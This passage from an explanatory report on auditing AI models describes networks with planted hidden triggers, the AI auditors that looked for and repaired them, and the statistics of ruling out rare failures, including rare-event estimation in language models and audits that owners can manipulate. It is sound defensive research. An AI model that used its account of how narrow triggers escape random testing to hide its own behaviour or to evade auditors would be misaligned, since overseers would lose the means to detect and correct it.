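But a narrow fault can be hard to find even in a model with few inputs. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, tested networks with only eight inputs. The networks decided whether a request to plan radiotherapy for head and neck cancer could go to automated planning or needed a physicist. In some networks, one of the safety rules did not work. Others had a hidden trigger that made them approve certain requests if the volume to be treated was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres.

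Claude Opus 5.5 could send each network up to 150 requests of its own design. It found all five broader faults but only one of the three triggers, and the range it reported for that trigger was 4.5 times too wide. When it had the weights instead, it again found only one of the three triggers, this time in a different network.

The trigger is hard to find because only about one in 400 random requests would meet its conditions. A set of 150 random requests would miss it about 69% of the time. By contrast, the under-predicted groups in the stroke models contained 6% to 13% of patients. GPT-6 Astra could also send many invented patients in a single calculation, so it was not limited to 150.

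Auditors also need to be able to recognise a wrong answer. The radiotherapy networks were supposed to follow four exact rules, so a computer could compare their decisions with the correct ones. Nusrat and Nusrat ran all 21 networks in their main test on about 400,000 requests in 0.4 seconds. The faulty networks made at least 354 errors each, while the healthy ones made no more than three. The test separated the two groups even though it left out requests inside the trigger's range, because the networks with triggers also made errors elsewhere.

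There is no such rule book for stroke patients, so GPT-6 Astra had to judge whether a prediction was consistent with the patient's other characteristics and with medical knowledge. Text can be even harder to judge, because people may disagree about whether a single answer is flattering or merely polite.

The number of inputs therefore explains only part of the difference. A fault is easiest to find when it is broad, depends on few inputs and produces clearly wrong answers. Some hidden behaviours in language models are broad. For example, 60 of 64 audits found a strong concern for animal welfare through ordinary chat, despite the vast number of possible messages. In AuditBench, the best black-box tools also did better than the white-box tools, which contradicts the idea that white-box access makes up for the size of the search.

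White-box access has a clearer advantage for repair because nobody can edit weights without it. Claude Opus 5.5 corrected all 16 faults that it identified from the radiotherapy networks' weights, usually by changing about three of a network's 433 numbers. But several repairs used numbers so large that they failed in the less precise arithmetic that computers often use to run networks faster. Most of these networks then sent every request to automated planning, including those that needed a physicist. Auditors should therefore test a repaired model in the form people will use.

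### How many clean tests rule out a rare fault

If an auditor tests n random cases and sees no failures, the failure rate may still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the rate p at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

The number of clean tests needed therefore grows in proportion to the rarity of the fault:

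| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion |

If one test fails, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the auditor needs about 47,000 tests to rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000. Getting the same assurance for each of ten groups of people takes 300,000 clean tests instead of 30,000. The calculation also assumes that the test cases represent actual use, that the auditor recognises every failure and that the owner does not change the system.

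The same rule applies to tests of auditors. Liu and Yang's script missed none of 24 planted faults, so the upper bound on its miss rate for similar faults is about 3/24, or one in eight.

For language models with many users, very low failure rates can be material. If a model answers 100 million questions a day and gives dangerous advice once in 10 million answers, it does so about ten times a day. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats direct sampling as infeasible for estimating probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that samples with no failures cannot distinguish between extremely small probabilities, such as one in 10 billion and one in 100 billion billion.

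Researchers can reduce the number of tests by breaking a rare event into less rare steps. Suppose a score measures how close an answer is to being dangerous. If one answer in ten reaches the first level, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on through five levels, the probability of reaching the last is:

1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100,000

The auditor could estimate this from 5,000 tests, 1,000 at each level, whereas 5,000 ordinary tests would probably produce no dangerous answers.

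A model's internal activity can help auditors estimate how often rare failures occur. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use it to judge which partly written answers are most likely to end in a specified failure. They then run more of their tests on those answers and correct the estimate for the oversampling. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than with direct sampling. The auditor still has to specify the failure in advance, so these methods are better at measuring known dangers than at discovering unknown ones.

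Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that if an owner's models are flexible enough to fit any data, no choice of queries can beat random sampling for robustly estimating properties such as whether two groups receive favourable decisions equally often.

Auditors of ordinary models usually assume that a model behaves similarly on similar inputs. For example, an auditor who tests a stroke model on patients aged 60, 70 and 80 assumes that it does not behave wildly differently at 75. This assumption is often reasonable, and it allows a few well-chosen queries to cover many cases. It fails when a narrow trigger changes the model's behavior, which is why Casper and colleagues say that a finite number of queries guarantees nothing without further assumptions.

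A regulator must therefore decide who bears the burden of proof when the evidence is incomplete. Cen and Alur compare an audit to a legal case, in which one side starts with the benefit of the doubt. Suppose the law allows a serious failure in fewer than one case in 10,000, and an auditor finds none in 1,000 random tests. The system passes if the regulator presumes that it complies, because the results don't contradict that presumption. If the regulator presumes non-compliance, the owner still needs about 29,000 more tests without a serious failure.
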